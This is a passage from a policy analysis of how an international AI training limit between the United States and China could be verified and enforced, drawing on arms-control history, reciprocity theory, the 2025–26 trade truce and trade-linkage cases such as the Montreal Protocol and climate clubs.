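Inspectors could check a random sample of records. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But the device would not help find hidden data centres, and it exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration.

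Measuring electricity inside a data centre is simpler but gives weaker evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone put only a loose limit on hidden computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related idea on the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, but this is still far from monitoring a data centre with 100,000 of them.

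Controls inside the chip could eventually give the clearest evidence. Nvidia's H100 can already prove some facts about the software it is running, but not yet across the many chips a frontier training run needs. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, are the least mature. Until they exist, governments that want high confidence may have to switch off chips and let inspectors monitor the idle hardware. That would work, but Barnett treats it as a last resort because it also ends permitted and profitable uses of AI.

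### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Insiders have exposed several secret weapons programmes that inspections had not uncovered. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors. In 2002 an opposition group revealed nuclear work that Iran had begun in secret a few years earlier. Insiders can therefore provide decisive evidence, but nobody can rely on them to do so within ten months.

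Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready, because they need no complex technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. An engineer who reports a secret project takes a much greater risk in a country without independent courts. Interviews can also fail, since some people lie well. Whistleblowing may work better for AI than in most other cases if Barnett is right that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable systems. If a government moved many of them into a secret project, their colleagues might notice.

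Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its consent, so their work can continue after its government sends inspectors home. But other countries find it hard to check what the agencies report, and publishing the evidence can reveal how they got it. A rival that plans to respond alone can keep the evidence secret, but one that needs allies to join in will have to share some of it. Public sources give little idea of how well agencies could find hidden AI projects.

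### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating only half explains why rivals seldom limit their weapons. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. States refuse because checks good enough to reassure a rival may also reveal other things that endanger the state being inspected.

An invented example shows how this can rule out an agreement. Suppose each side gets 3 from keeping the deal, and deterring cheating takes at least a 50% chance of detection. Without inspectors, the monitoring side would get 1 from abandoning the deal and starting a conflict. Inspections also give it military information, which adds 0.5 to what it would get from conflict for every 10 percentage points of detection. At 40% detection, it would get 3 from conflict, the same as from keeping the deal. The inspected side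 cannot safely allow more than that, so they cannot agree on the 50% needed to deter cheating. If the information added only 0.3 per 10 points, the safe limit would be about 67%, and they could agree.

Iraq is the clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Proving that the programmes had ended would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security to them, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the war in 2003.

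Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in stock. China could similarly worry that AI inspections would reveal how many of its chips were old or unreliable.

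Negotiators can sometimes reduce what a check reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors for what became the INF Treaty go almost anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Cankaya and colleagues' device is also meant to limit what a check reveals.

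Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, a deal would be possible even when the response to cheating was slow. The victim would see the breach at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so it would have lost nothing by signing. This may not hold for AI, because if the leading power kept adding chips during a pause, its rival would be in a worse position when the pause ended than when it began.

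Their cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but other scholars put more weight on domestic politics or on leaders' belief that they could win an arms race. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that domestic uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can also make rivals more willing to agree.

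The conflict between transparency and security should ease if a neutral body does the inspecting, if satellites and sensors improve, or if both societies are open. A neutral body would be difficult to agree on with a US administration that objects to global governance. The two countries are also not equally open. China can learn a good deal about American data centres from permits and company documents, while the United States can learn less about Chinese ones. During the Cold War, a similar imbalance led Washington to ask for inspections and Moscow to resist them.

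### Civilian and military uses of the same technology

Almost every technology that states have tried to limit also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied 24 of them and found that two features matter for arms control. Inspectors have to look more closely when military use is hard to tell from civilian use, and they might see more unrelated secrets when armies and businesses use the technology widely.

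| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: limits with spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern spacecraft: almost no limits that work |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Inspections might have shown what a spacecraft was for, but the United States was unwilling to reveal so much about its military and commercial satellites.

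They place AI in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems look alike and the technology is spreading into everything. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they have. But others could then respond only after the damage, which would probably be too late for a breakout that could be decisive within months.

A limit on all large training runs, civilian and military, would avoid part of the problem because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for their economies. A training limit would be cheaper because existing models could stay in use, but it would still cost AI companies a great deal.

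Inspectors would still have to tell training from other heavy computing. Ansari reports that software can do this with 95% accuracy when the data centre's operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a deceptive operator. Inspection would also still risk exposing other secrets, because one data centre may hold a company's best models and its customers' data. The United States once rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect commercial secrets, and AI developers would have at least as much to protect.

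### What is hard to see

Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. A researcher may discover how to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, and the discovery may fit in a short document. Inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work, as Barnett suggests, but a government might refuse to allow inspections of any secret military laboratory. It then could not prove that it had none, even if that were true.

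AI systems that do research would make interviews much less useful. A secret project would need fewer human experts, so fewer people could report it or be noticed missing. The systems could also do much of their work on chips that the agreement allows for running existing models. Checking for this would mean examining how people and companies use AI, which is more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

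Smaller training runs are hard to spot too, especially if developers spread them over many sites. Some companies have already trained models by linking computers on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models were small compared with the leading systems, with up to 10 billion weights. Ansari warns that if the technique keeps improving, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

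### How soon the opportunity could close

Verification becomes harder as training needs fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a model that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 1,000 in about two years. At the fastest rate, the same drop would happen in about seven months.

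New hardware will probably arrive later than that. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that can securely record their own computing, and 4 more years for enough data centres to install them. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China may make more of its own advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the same controls everywhere.

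Barnett thinks there is no clear point of no return, so governments may not notice when they have waited too long. Some changes are also much harder to undo than others. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s, but it is almost impossible to make researchers everywhere forget a better algorithm. An agreement in the next few years would have to rely mainly on declarations, chip tracking, satellites, inspectors and intelligence. Together, these methods work much better for a high training limit and large sites than for a low limit and small ones.

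### Leaving in the open

Even perfect verification would guard only against secret breaches. The leading power could give notice, send the inspectors home and resume training openly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can do this by closing itself to monitoring before it arms. It gives up surprise, but its rival can no longer use what inspectors learn. A leading power with most of the world's chips may not need surprise, and if it would rather race than pause, better monitoring will not keep it in the agreement.

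## Using reciprocity: how the other side answers a breach

Inspectors can tell China that an American developer has broken a training limit, but they cannot make the developer stop. China would have to respond itself, most simply by breaking the same limit. The threat of that response can deter a government that does not care about its reputation for keeping promises, as long as it cares about what its rival builds.

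### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, distinguishes two ways in which states return favours and injuries. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as when two countries each cut the same tariff by ten points. In diffuse reciprocity, a state contributes to a group of countries and expects the group to treat it well over the years, without measuring the exchange so exactly.

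The idea came partly from the sociologist Peter Blau. In Keohane's summary of Blau, the parties to an economic exchange specify exactly what each will get, so they need no trust, while a social exchange relies on a general sense of obligation. Diffuse reciprocity also needs that sense of obligation, so it works badly with a leading power that has contempt for norms. Such a government can take what the group offers and give little back, and it may be years before anyone is sure of this. In a specific exchange, its partner can withhold the next instalment as soon as the government fails to deliver one.

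Specific reciprocity has its own weaknesses. The parties have to agree on what counts as equal, and each tends to overvalue what it gives up. If the United States switched off 10,000 Nvidia chips, China might offer to switch off 10,000 slower Huawei chips, and Washington would probably object. Retaliation can also turn into a feud.

### Designing the response

Negotiators can settle much of the response before anyone breaks the rules. An invented schedule for a US-China training limit might look like this:

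| Breach | Response by the other side | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration is missing | It withholds the same information | The declaration arrives |
| A state turns inspectors away from a site | It closes a comparable site to inspectors | Inspectors get in |
| A state trains a model above the limit | It trains with as much computation as the violator used | It has caught up, and inspectors confirm that both have stopped |
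| A state abandons the limit altogether | It drops the limit too | The two sides negotiate a new agreement |

The third response lasts longer than the breach because the violator keeps the model it trained even after it stops training. The victim needs time to catch up before both sides stop again.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives matching a legal basis, since it allows one party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it after a serious breach by the other. But the two sides are not equally able to match a breach. China has roughly a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, so the right to match an American training run does little for China if it cannot spare the chips. The weaker side may need a further right, such as being allowed to add chips that the agreement would otherwise have kept idle.

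The size of a response matters most when the two sides see the same event differently. Suppose each overestimates the other's last breach by 20% and matches what it thinks it saw. After five rounds, the breaches are about two and a half times their original size. If each answers with only 80% of what it thinks it saw, the breaches shrink by 4% a round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a similar suggestion in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), that returning nine tenths of a tit for a tat might prevent endless retaliation. But a milder response deters less, and a leading power with a lot to gain from a breach might be willing to accept it.

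A response also has to come within the response window. Automatic responses are fast, but a false alarm would trigger them too. Mild steps such as withholding data could be automatic, while leaders decide whether to restart training.

The leading power should not be able to veto a finding against itself. A technical body could report the facts and leave each government to decide how to respond. A government could then exaggerate a minor breach as an excuse to restart, but it could also find an excuse without the agreement.

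### Why small steps help

Suppose the United States and China each agree to switch off 100,000 chips. If one switches off all 100,000 at once and the other does nothing, the first has given up its chips without getting anything in return. If they go in ten steps of 10,000, and each checks that the other has completed the last step before taking the next, neither can fall more than 10,000 chips behind at the declared sites.

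Small steps also make cheating less attractive, even to a government that doesn't care about its reputation. Suppose an agreement has ten steps, and at each one a government gives up 2 and gets 3 from the other side's matching step, for a net gain of 1. Cheating on the first step saves it 2 but loses the 9 it would have gained from the remaining steps. If all ten steps were combined into a single exchange, cheating would save 20 and there would be no later steps to lose.

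Cheating on the tenth and last step saves 2 and loses nothing, so both sides expect it. Cheating on the ninth step then puts no later cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Keohane points out that this collapse depends on perfect information, and that even a little uncertainty between the players can make it rational to reciprocate. Designers can also avoid a known last step, for example by making keeping chips idle, inspections and data exchanges permanent duties that either side can suspend.

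Some concessions cannot be split into small steps. A government cannot reveal a data centre's location gradually, and a research insight may be useful as soon as it leaks. Small steps at declared sites also do not limit a breakout at a hidden one.

### Who would carry out the threat?

The weaker party's threat to restart is credible only if it would rather race than stay paused after a breach. In Gan's example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and staying paused is worth 0.6. But if the leading power could punish the restart with tariffs or sanctions that reduced the value of racing by 0.5, racing would be worth only 0.5, and the weaker party would stay paused. The leading power could then break the agreement without the weaker party resuming the race.

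The weaker party can make its threat more believable by keeping engineers employed, chips maintained and a training plan ready, but the same preparations would help it cheat. An agreement could let both sides keep equal, declared reserves that inspectors would count. This would somewhat raise the risk of breakout but allow a faster response to a breach.

Adding more parties creates what Thompson calls the sanctioners' dilemma. Every country that a breach harms gains if somebody punishes it, but only those that punish bear the burden. Suppose each of ten countries loses 3 from a breach, and punishing it effectively means giving up 10. Together they lose 30, so punishment is worthwhile for the group, but no country will give up 10 to avoid losing 3. If they could share the burden equally, each would give up only 1. A rival that lost 12 from the breach would punish it alone.

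If the United States broke an AI agreement, China would probably be the rival to respond. A two-party agreement has the advantage of making that responsibility clear. A country that quits a larger agreement loses more cooperation, as Schmidt found, but each member also has a better excuse to leave the response to someone else.

Thompson is fairly hopeful that institutions can ease the dilemma. They can clarify an ambiguous rule, establish what the accused state did, and make it easier to believe that the punishing state is defending the rule and not just its own interests. Governments that believe this are less likely to oppose the punishment and may help pay for it, as many did when the United States led the coalition against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A punishing state can also buy support. Suppose backing the punishment would leave another government 2 units worse off, while that government's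 opposition would leave the punishing state 5 units worse off. Both gain if the punishing state pays the other government 3 units for its support.

Joint retaliation works less well when the leading power is the violator, because other governments depend on its trade or military aid and would hesitate to take part. Japan or Germany would find it very hard to join China in retaliating against Washington, even with solid proof of a breach.

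The historical record is a poor guide to how often threats like these work. As Thompson observes, a threat that deters a breach never has to be carried out, so the sanctions we see come mostly from cases where the threat failed.

### The US-China trade truce

The best current example of reciprocity between the United States and China is their trade truce. In April 2025 each kept raising its tariffs in response to the other, until the American rate on most Chinese goods was 145% and the Chinese rate on American goods was 125%. China also began to restrict exports of some rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. In May both countries cut their tariff rates by 115 percentage points.

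The dispute flared up again in the autumn. At the end of September the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, and then the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend the latest measures. Their main moves since then have been these:

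| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut one set of tariffs by 10 points | Suspended the October controls for a year, suspended retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy soybeans |
| 9 November 2026 | Extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 | Extended its suspension of the October controls to the same date |
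| 16–17 November 2026 | Restricted remote access to advanced AI chips | Threatened countermeasures |
| 24 November 2026 | | Extended a separate suspension of export controls to 27 January 2027 |

The terms come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). A law firm's client alert, *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes the core of the deal as a direct swap in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China delayed its October controls in return. The renewals also matched. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on the day China announced its own two-month extension, which AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also continued to suspend export controls on 16 American entities, according to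 Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

Each side has accused the other of falling short. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but not enough other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Washington was also still unhappy about the supply of rare earths. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes a White House statement about returning shipments to "appropriate levels". China had paused the October controls, but a government that issues export licences can also delay them, and outsiders can't easily tell deliberate delays from ordinary administrative ones.

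China's main complaint, in November, was about a new US rule on overseas data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule requires centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, and that Washington issued it on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). However, the White House's list of American commitments contains no promise to stop adding chip controls, so Washington could hurt China without ending any of the suspensions it had agreed to. An AI agreement that listed only particular training runs or sites would leave a similar gap.

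China did not carry out its threat that month. A week later it extended another of its suspensions (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). This suspension covers gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons.

### Did fear of retaliation keep the truce?

Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation for why the truce held. Both sides had shown in 2025 that they would accept losses to hurt the other, so each could expect retaliation. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) noted that Chinese controls would return automatically if the truce lapsed, and could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighters. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that American pressure had failed partly because China, with about 70% of the world's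 rare-earth supply, could retaliate. Concern for its reputation is an unlikely reason for the administration to have kept the truce, since it has left or dismissed so many other agreements.

There are other explanations. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) suggests that Beijing is relying on Xi's rapport with Trump, wants calm before a leadership congress in 2027, and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes Beijing as more interested in strengthening its long-term position than in winning breakthroughs. Porter's *The trade war with China is not over* (2026) argues that neither side has built the assurances that would prevent new hostilities, and that both are preparing for the next round.

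These explanations overlap, since a government waiting for a better moment to fight still has to fear retaliation now. Thirteen months of truce is not enough to tell the explanations apart, but they predict different things later. If the leaders' rapport matters most, the truce should weaken when one of them leaves office. If mutual dependence matters most, the truce should weaken as the United States finds other sources of rare earths and China makes better chips, whoever is in charge.

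The truce shows that two rivals can hold back particular measures for over a year with no court and little trust. An AI limit would be harder to protect this way because a training run that breaks it may stay hidden for months, while a tariff is public on the day it takes effect. A government can also remove a tariff, but a trained model remains after the run ends.

### When both sides walk away: INF and New START

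The threat of a matching breach deters a government only if that government would dislike the result. The INF Treaty ended because the United States and Russia were both willing to do without it. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The accusations continued for more than four years without changing either side's behaviour.

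In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty, and Russia followed the next day. The treaty ended that August, and within three weeks the United States had tested a missile the treaty would have prohibited. This response matched the breach but was not very frightening, because Russia wanted its missile and American planners wanted similar ones in Asia, where China had built up a large force outside the treaty. In the notation of the payoff condition, R had risen close to C for both. An AI limit between two countries could fail in the same way if a third country was catching up.

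New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had a more mixed outcome. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sending twice-yearly data on its forces, then stopped notifying Russia of missile movements and revoked inspectors' visas. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Russia did not, probably because it objected to American support for Ukraine and cared less about losing some data. Both countries still promised to keep to the limits on weapons, perhaps because they were more willing to give up transparency than to start a build-up that the other could match.

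The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired in February 2026 he called for a new treaty instead of an extension. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

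That left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to pursue disarmament negotiations but sets no ceiling on warheads. Mostly specific reciprocity still restrained the two countries, along with the money and time needed to add weapons. Each has spare warheads and missiles that can carry more of them. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that the two could roughly double their deployed arsenals, so neither would stay ahead for long by expanding. But without inspections, each relies on intelligence to tell whether the other is holding back, and satellites can count missile silos much more easily than the warheads inside a missile.

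### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

A state that expected to lose a race might respond to a breakout by attacking the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter the bid. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

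The threat could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to physical attacks. It does not require the weaker state to win a race or the leading power to care about its reputation. Sabotage might also contribute to the 50% chance of stopping a breakout that the earlier example required.

Breaches are hard to detect. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of how close a project is to superintelligence, because a better algorithm may need fewer of them. A rival might therefore miss a real breakout, or attack a project that was no threat.

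The threshold for an attack is also unclear. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI projects improve gradually, so it is hard to say which model or training run would justify sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for drawing the line earlier, before AI systems can rapidly improve their successors, so that rivals still have time to act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM, arguing that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity about where the line is. That may be true of a threat to retaliate after an attack, but it is less reassuring when the threat is to strike first on uncertain intelligence.

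Escalation is probably the strongest objection. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that the nuclear comparison holds and warn that a policy of preventive attack could lead to war. A cyberattack on one of the leading power's many large data centres might delay it by only weeks, and an attack on enough of them to matter would look much more like the start of a war. A weaker state might hesitate to go that far against a nuclear power, and the leading power could count on that.

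An agreed training limit would make the threat of sabotage somewhat less dangerous, because both sides would know what counted as a breach and inspectors could correct some false alarms. A state could also respond to a breach first by restarting its own programme, and keep sabotage for a breakout that nothing else could stop in time.

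## Linking AI commitments to trade, chips and minerals

A government that gains little from an AI limit may still keep it if a breach would mean losing something else it wants, such as minerals, export sales or market access. Issue linkage ties compliance in one field to benefits or penalties in another. It is well suited to influencing a leading power that ignores its reputation, because the loss is material and does not depend on whether others trust that power.

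Suppose a U.S. limit on AI training benefits China by 4 units and harms the United States by 1, while a guaranteed supply of Chinese rare earths benefits the United States by 4 and harms China by 1. Neither government would make its concession without getting something in return. If they exchange the two, each gains 3, and each can withdraw its concession if the other stops complying. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, describes earlier work that found the same effect when two governments valued different issues and could not cooperate on either one alone.

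### Adding a material loss to the condition

Let L be what a government loses per period in other fields once others discover its breach. After discovery it gets R − L − λQ per period instead of R − λQ, so it complies if

**δⁿ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + L + λQ)**

L has no λ in front of it, so it counts in full even for a government that gives reputation no weight. With λ = 0 and the earlier values of T = 5, C = 3 and δ = 0.8, these are the longest delays, in periods, at which the government would still comply:

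| Payoff from racing (R) | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 (the same as C) | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A loss of 4 fully replaces the missing reputational cost. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls a matching breach an internal penalty and a loss in another field an external one. The bottom row matters most because only an external penalty can deter that government, and better verification alone could not hold it to the agreement.

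The table assumes that the loss lasts as long as the race. The loss would be a weaker deterrent if trading partners forgave the breach after a year. A breakout that gave the leading power a decisive advantage would be even harder to deter, since that power might be able to force the others to lift their penalties.

The penalty also has to apply both to countries that break the agreement and to those that leave it. The economist Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a country can avoid trade restrictions aimed only at non-members by joining the treaty and then not complying. If the restrictions applied only to members, a leading power could avoid them by giving notice and leaving.

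Linking an AI limit to a trade deal works only if the trade deal has enough deterrence to spare. Suppose a government would gain 3 and lose 8 by breaking the trade deal, and gain 6 and lose 4 by breaking the AI limit. Without linkage, it would break the AI limit. If breaking either agreement ends both, it would gain 9 and lose 12, so it keeps both. But if breaking the trade deal would gain it 7 instead of 3, breaking both would gain it 13 and lose it 12, so it would break both, including a trade deal it would have kept without linkage.

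Limão shows that when governments have already cut tariffs as far as they can enforce, linking trade to an unrelated issue strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Linkage can improve both if the policies interact, as a tariff on cars and an environmental tax on oil do. Even then, the harm being regulated has to cross borders, governments have to care a lot about it, and industries that compete with imports must not be too powerful. AI's harms would probably cross borders, but the other two conditions are doubtful for a government that plays down the risks and listens to its AI developers.

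The effect of linkage also depends on how much a second loss adds to the first. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linkage increases total enforcement power when the issues are substitutes and reduces it when they are complements. For example, if Washington needed both Taiwanese chips and Chinese magnets to build the same weapons, losing the magnets would hurt much less once it had lost the chips.

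### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with a trade penalty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned trade in these chemicals between members and non-members. Brack's *Trade and the Montreal Protocol* describes how the ban extended to products. Members had three years to list products that contained the chemicals, and members that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by submitting data that showed it was meeting the treaty's limits.

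Members never had to use the ban. Barrett thinks other countries believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped members by stopping CFC production from moving abroad. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban's main purpose had been to prevent that move or to attract members.

The treaty had other advantages. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that substitutes were fairly cheap, and that the companies making the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. Rich countries had also paid $2.27 billion towards poorer members' costs by July 2007. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) associates freer trade with faster ratification of the treaty's amendments. This is consistent with trade ties having helped, but does not prove that they did.

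The Montreal Protocol does not show whether a trade ban can bind a reluctant leading power, because the United States was one of its main supporters. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, suggested that similar clauses could draw the United States into what became the Paris Agreement, but the final text included none. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste does restrict trade with non-members, but the United States signed it in 1990 and never ratified it. Separate agreements let it keep trading waste with many members. Exemptions like these remove most of the pressure to join.

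A dispute over steel is better evidence that the United States can back down. It imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after World Trade Organization panels ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs, due to start in December 2003, on politically sensitive American goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

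The threat worked without any appeal to American reputation, but it took more than a year and a half. Barrett thinks such a delay is probably why the United States found it worthwhile to break the rules. In the earlier example of a breakout, the evidence had to arrive within ten months. The process used in the steel case is also no longer available in the same form, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

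Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, under which a country that exceeded its emissions target by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country could insist on a more generous target for that period, or miss that target too. An AI agreement that punished a breach by reducing the violator's future compute allowance would have the same defect, because it would rely on the leading power to punish itself.

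### Climate clubs

Nordhaus asked how large a trade penalty would have to be to make countries join a demanding climate agreement. In a climate club, each member sets a minimum price on carbon emissions at home, and all members charge the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus modelled 15 regions and tested four carbon prices, with tariffs from 0% to 10%:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
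|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring every region in |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $100, cutting emissions became so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariffs, because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive without raising the penalty for staying out. This is a serious problem for AI agreements, since a strict training limit would be much more like the $100 club than the $25 one.

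Nordhaus estimates whether the United States would gain from joining a climate club with a carbon price of $25 if all other rich countries were members. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining, but $36.7 billion of that comes from tariffs it would charge the remaining non-members. A government that already taxes most imports doesn't need a club to collect that revenue. Without it, joining would still be better by $7.4 billion.

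The penalty for staying out in this example is $15.6 billion a year, or about 0.1% of American output in 2011. That may be enough to change a decision about carbon prices, but it would hardly matter to a government that believed it was racing for lasting control of the most important technology in the world.

Nordhaus also assumes that non-members do not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) allow for retaliation in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* and calculate the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. If the European Union started the club alone, that price would be $36, and global emissions would fall by 13.4%. If the EU and the United States started it together, the price would be $53 and the cut 18.6%. With China as a third founder, the price would be $89 and the cut 28.0%, about two thirds of the cut that ideal carbon pricing could achieve.

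In this model, one large market can bring both the United States and China into an agreement, but only a fairly shallow one. The method for finding this result assumes that leaving the club damages a country's reputation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour checked the result without that assumption and found that no single country would gain by leaving. However, they assumed that governments care about economic welfare, which a leader determined to win a race might consider less important than winning.

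### Does AI meet the same conditions?

As in the ozone case, members of an AI agreement could restrict trade in the same goods that the agreement limits, namely AI chips and the machines that make them. A few companies supply these goods, so non-members would find them hard to replace.

The other conditions look worse:

- **Cheap compliance.** CFC users could switch to substitutes, but there is no substitute for a frontier training run that would satisfy a government trying to stay ahead.
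- **A penalty that helps those who impose it.** Montreal's members protected their own industries by banning trade. A chipmaker that stopped selling to American companies would lose its best customers.
- **Most of the market inside.** A chip club without the United States would lack the main designers and buyers of AI chips.
- **Visible breaches.** A country's absence from a treaty is obvious, while a secret training run may stay hidden for months.

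Nordhaus also warns, in a point relevant to AI, that the model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which the damage would be unlimited. Where such a threshold exists, several different groups of countries might be able to prevent disaster, so each country can hope that others will do it. Nordhaus thinks a club might then survive one country leaving, but not several joining and leaving.

### Who could put pressure on the United States?

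China Focus summarises the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for effective economic pressure. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than the target does, and the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere. The demand must also be small enough for the target to accept, because no amount of economic pressure will make a state give up something it regards as essential to its survival.

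Several countries meet the second condition in their dealings with the United States, but few meet the first. The speeds below are rough estimates because nobody has tried most of these measures against Washington.

| Who | What they could withhold | When the United States would feel it | Cost to those who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | Weeks to months | Its largest customers and perhaps American protection |
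| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | Major export sales and perhaps American protection |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines and their servicing | Months for servicing, years for machines | Sales, and American parts for the machines |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Months | Export sales and perhaps American protection |
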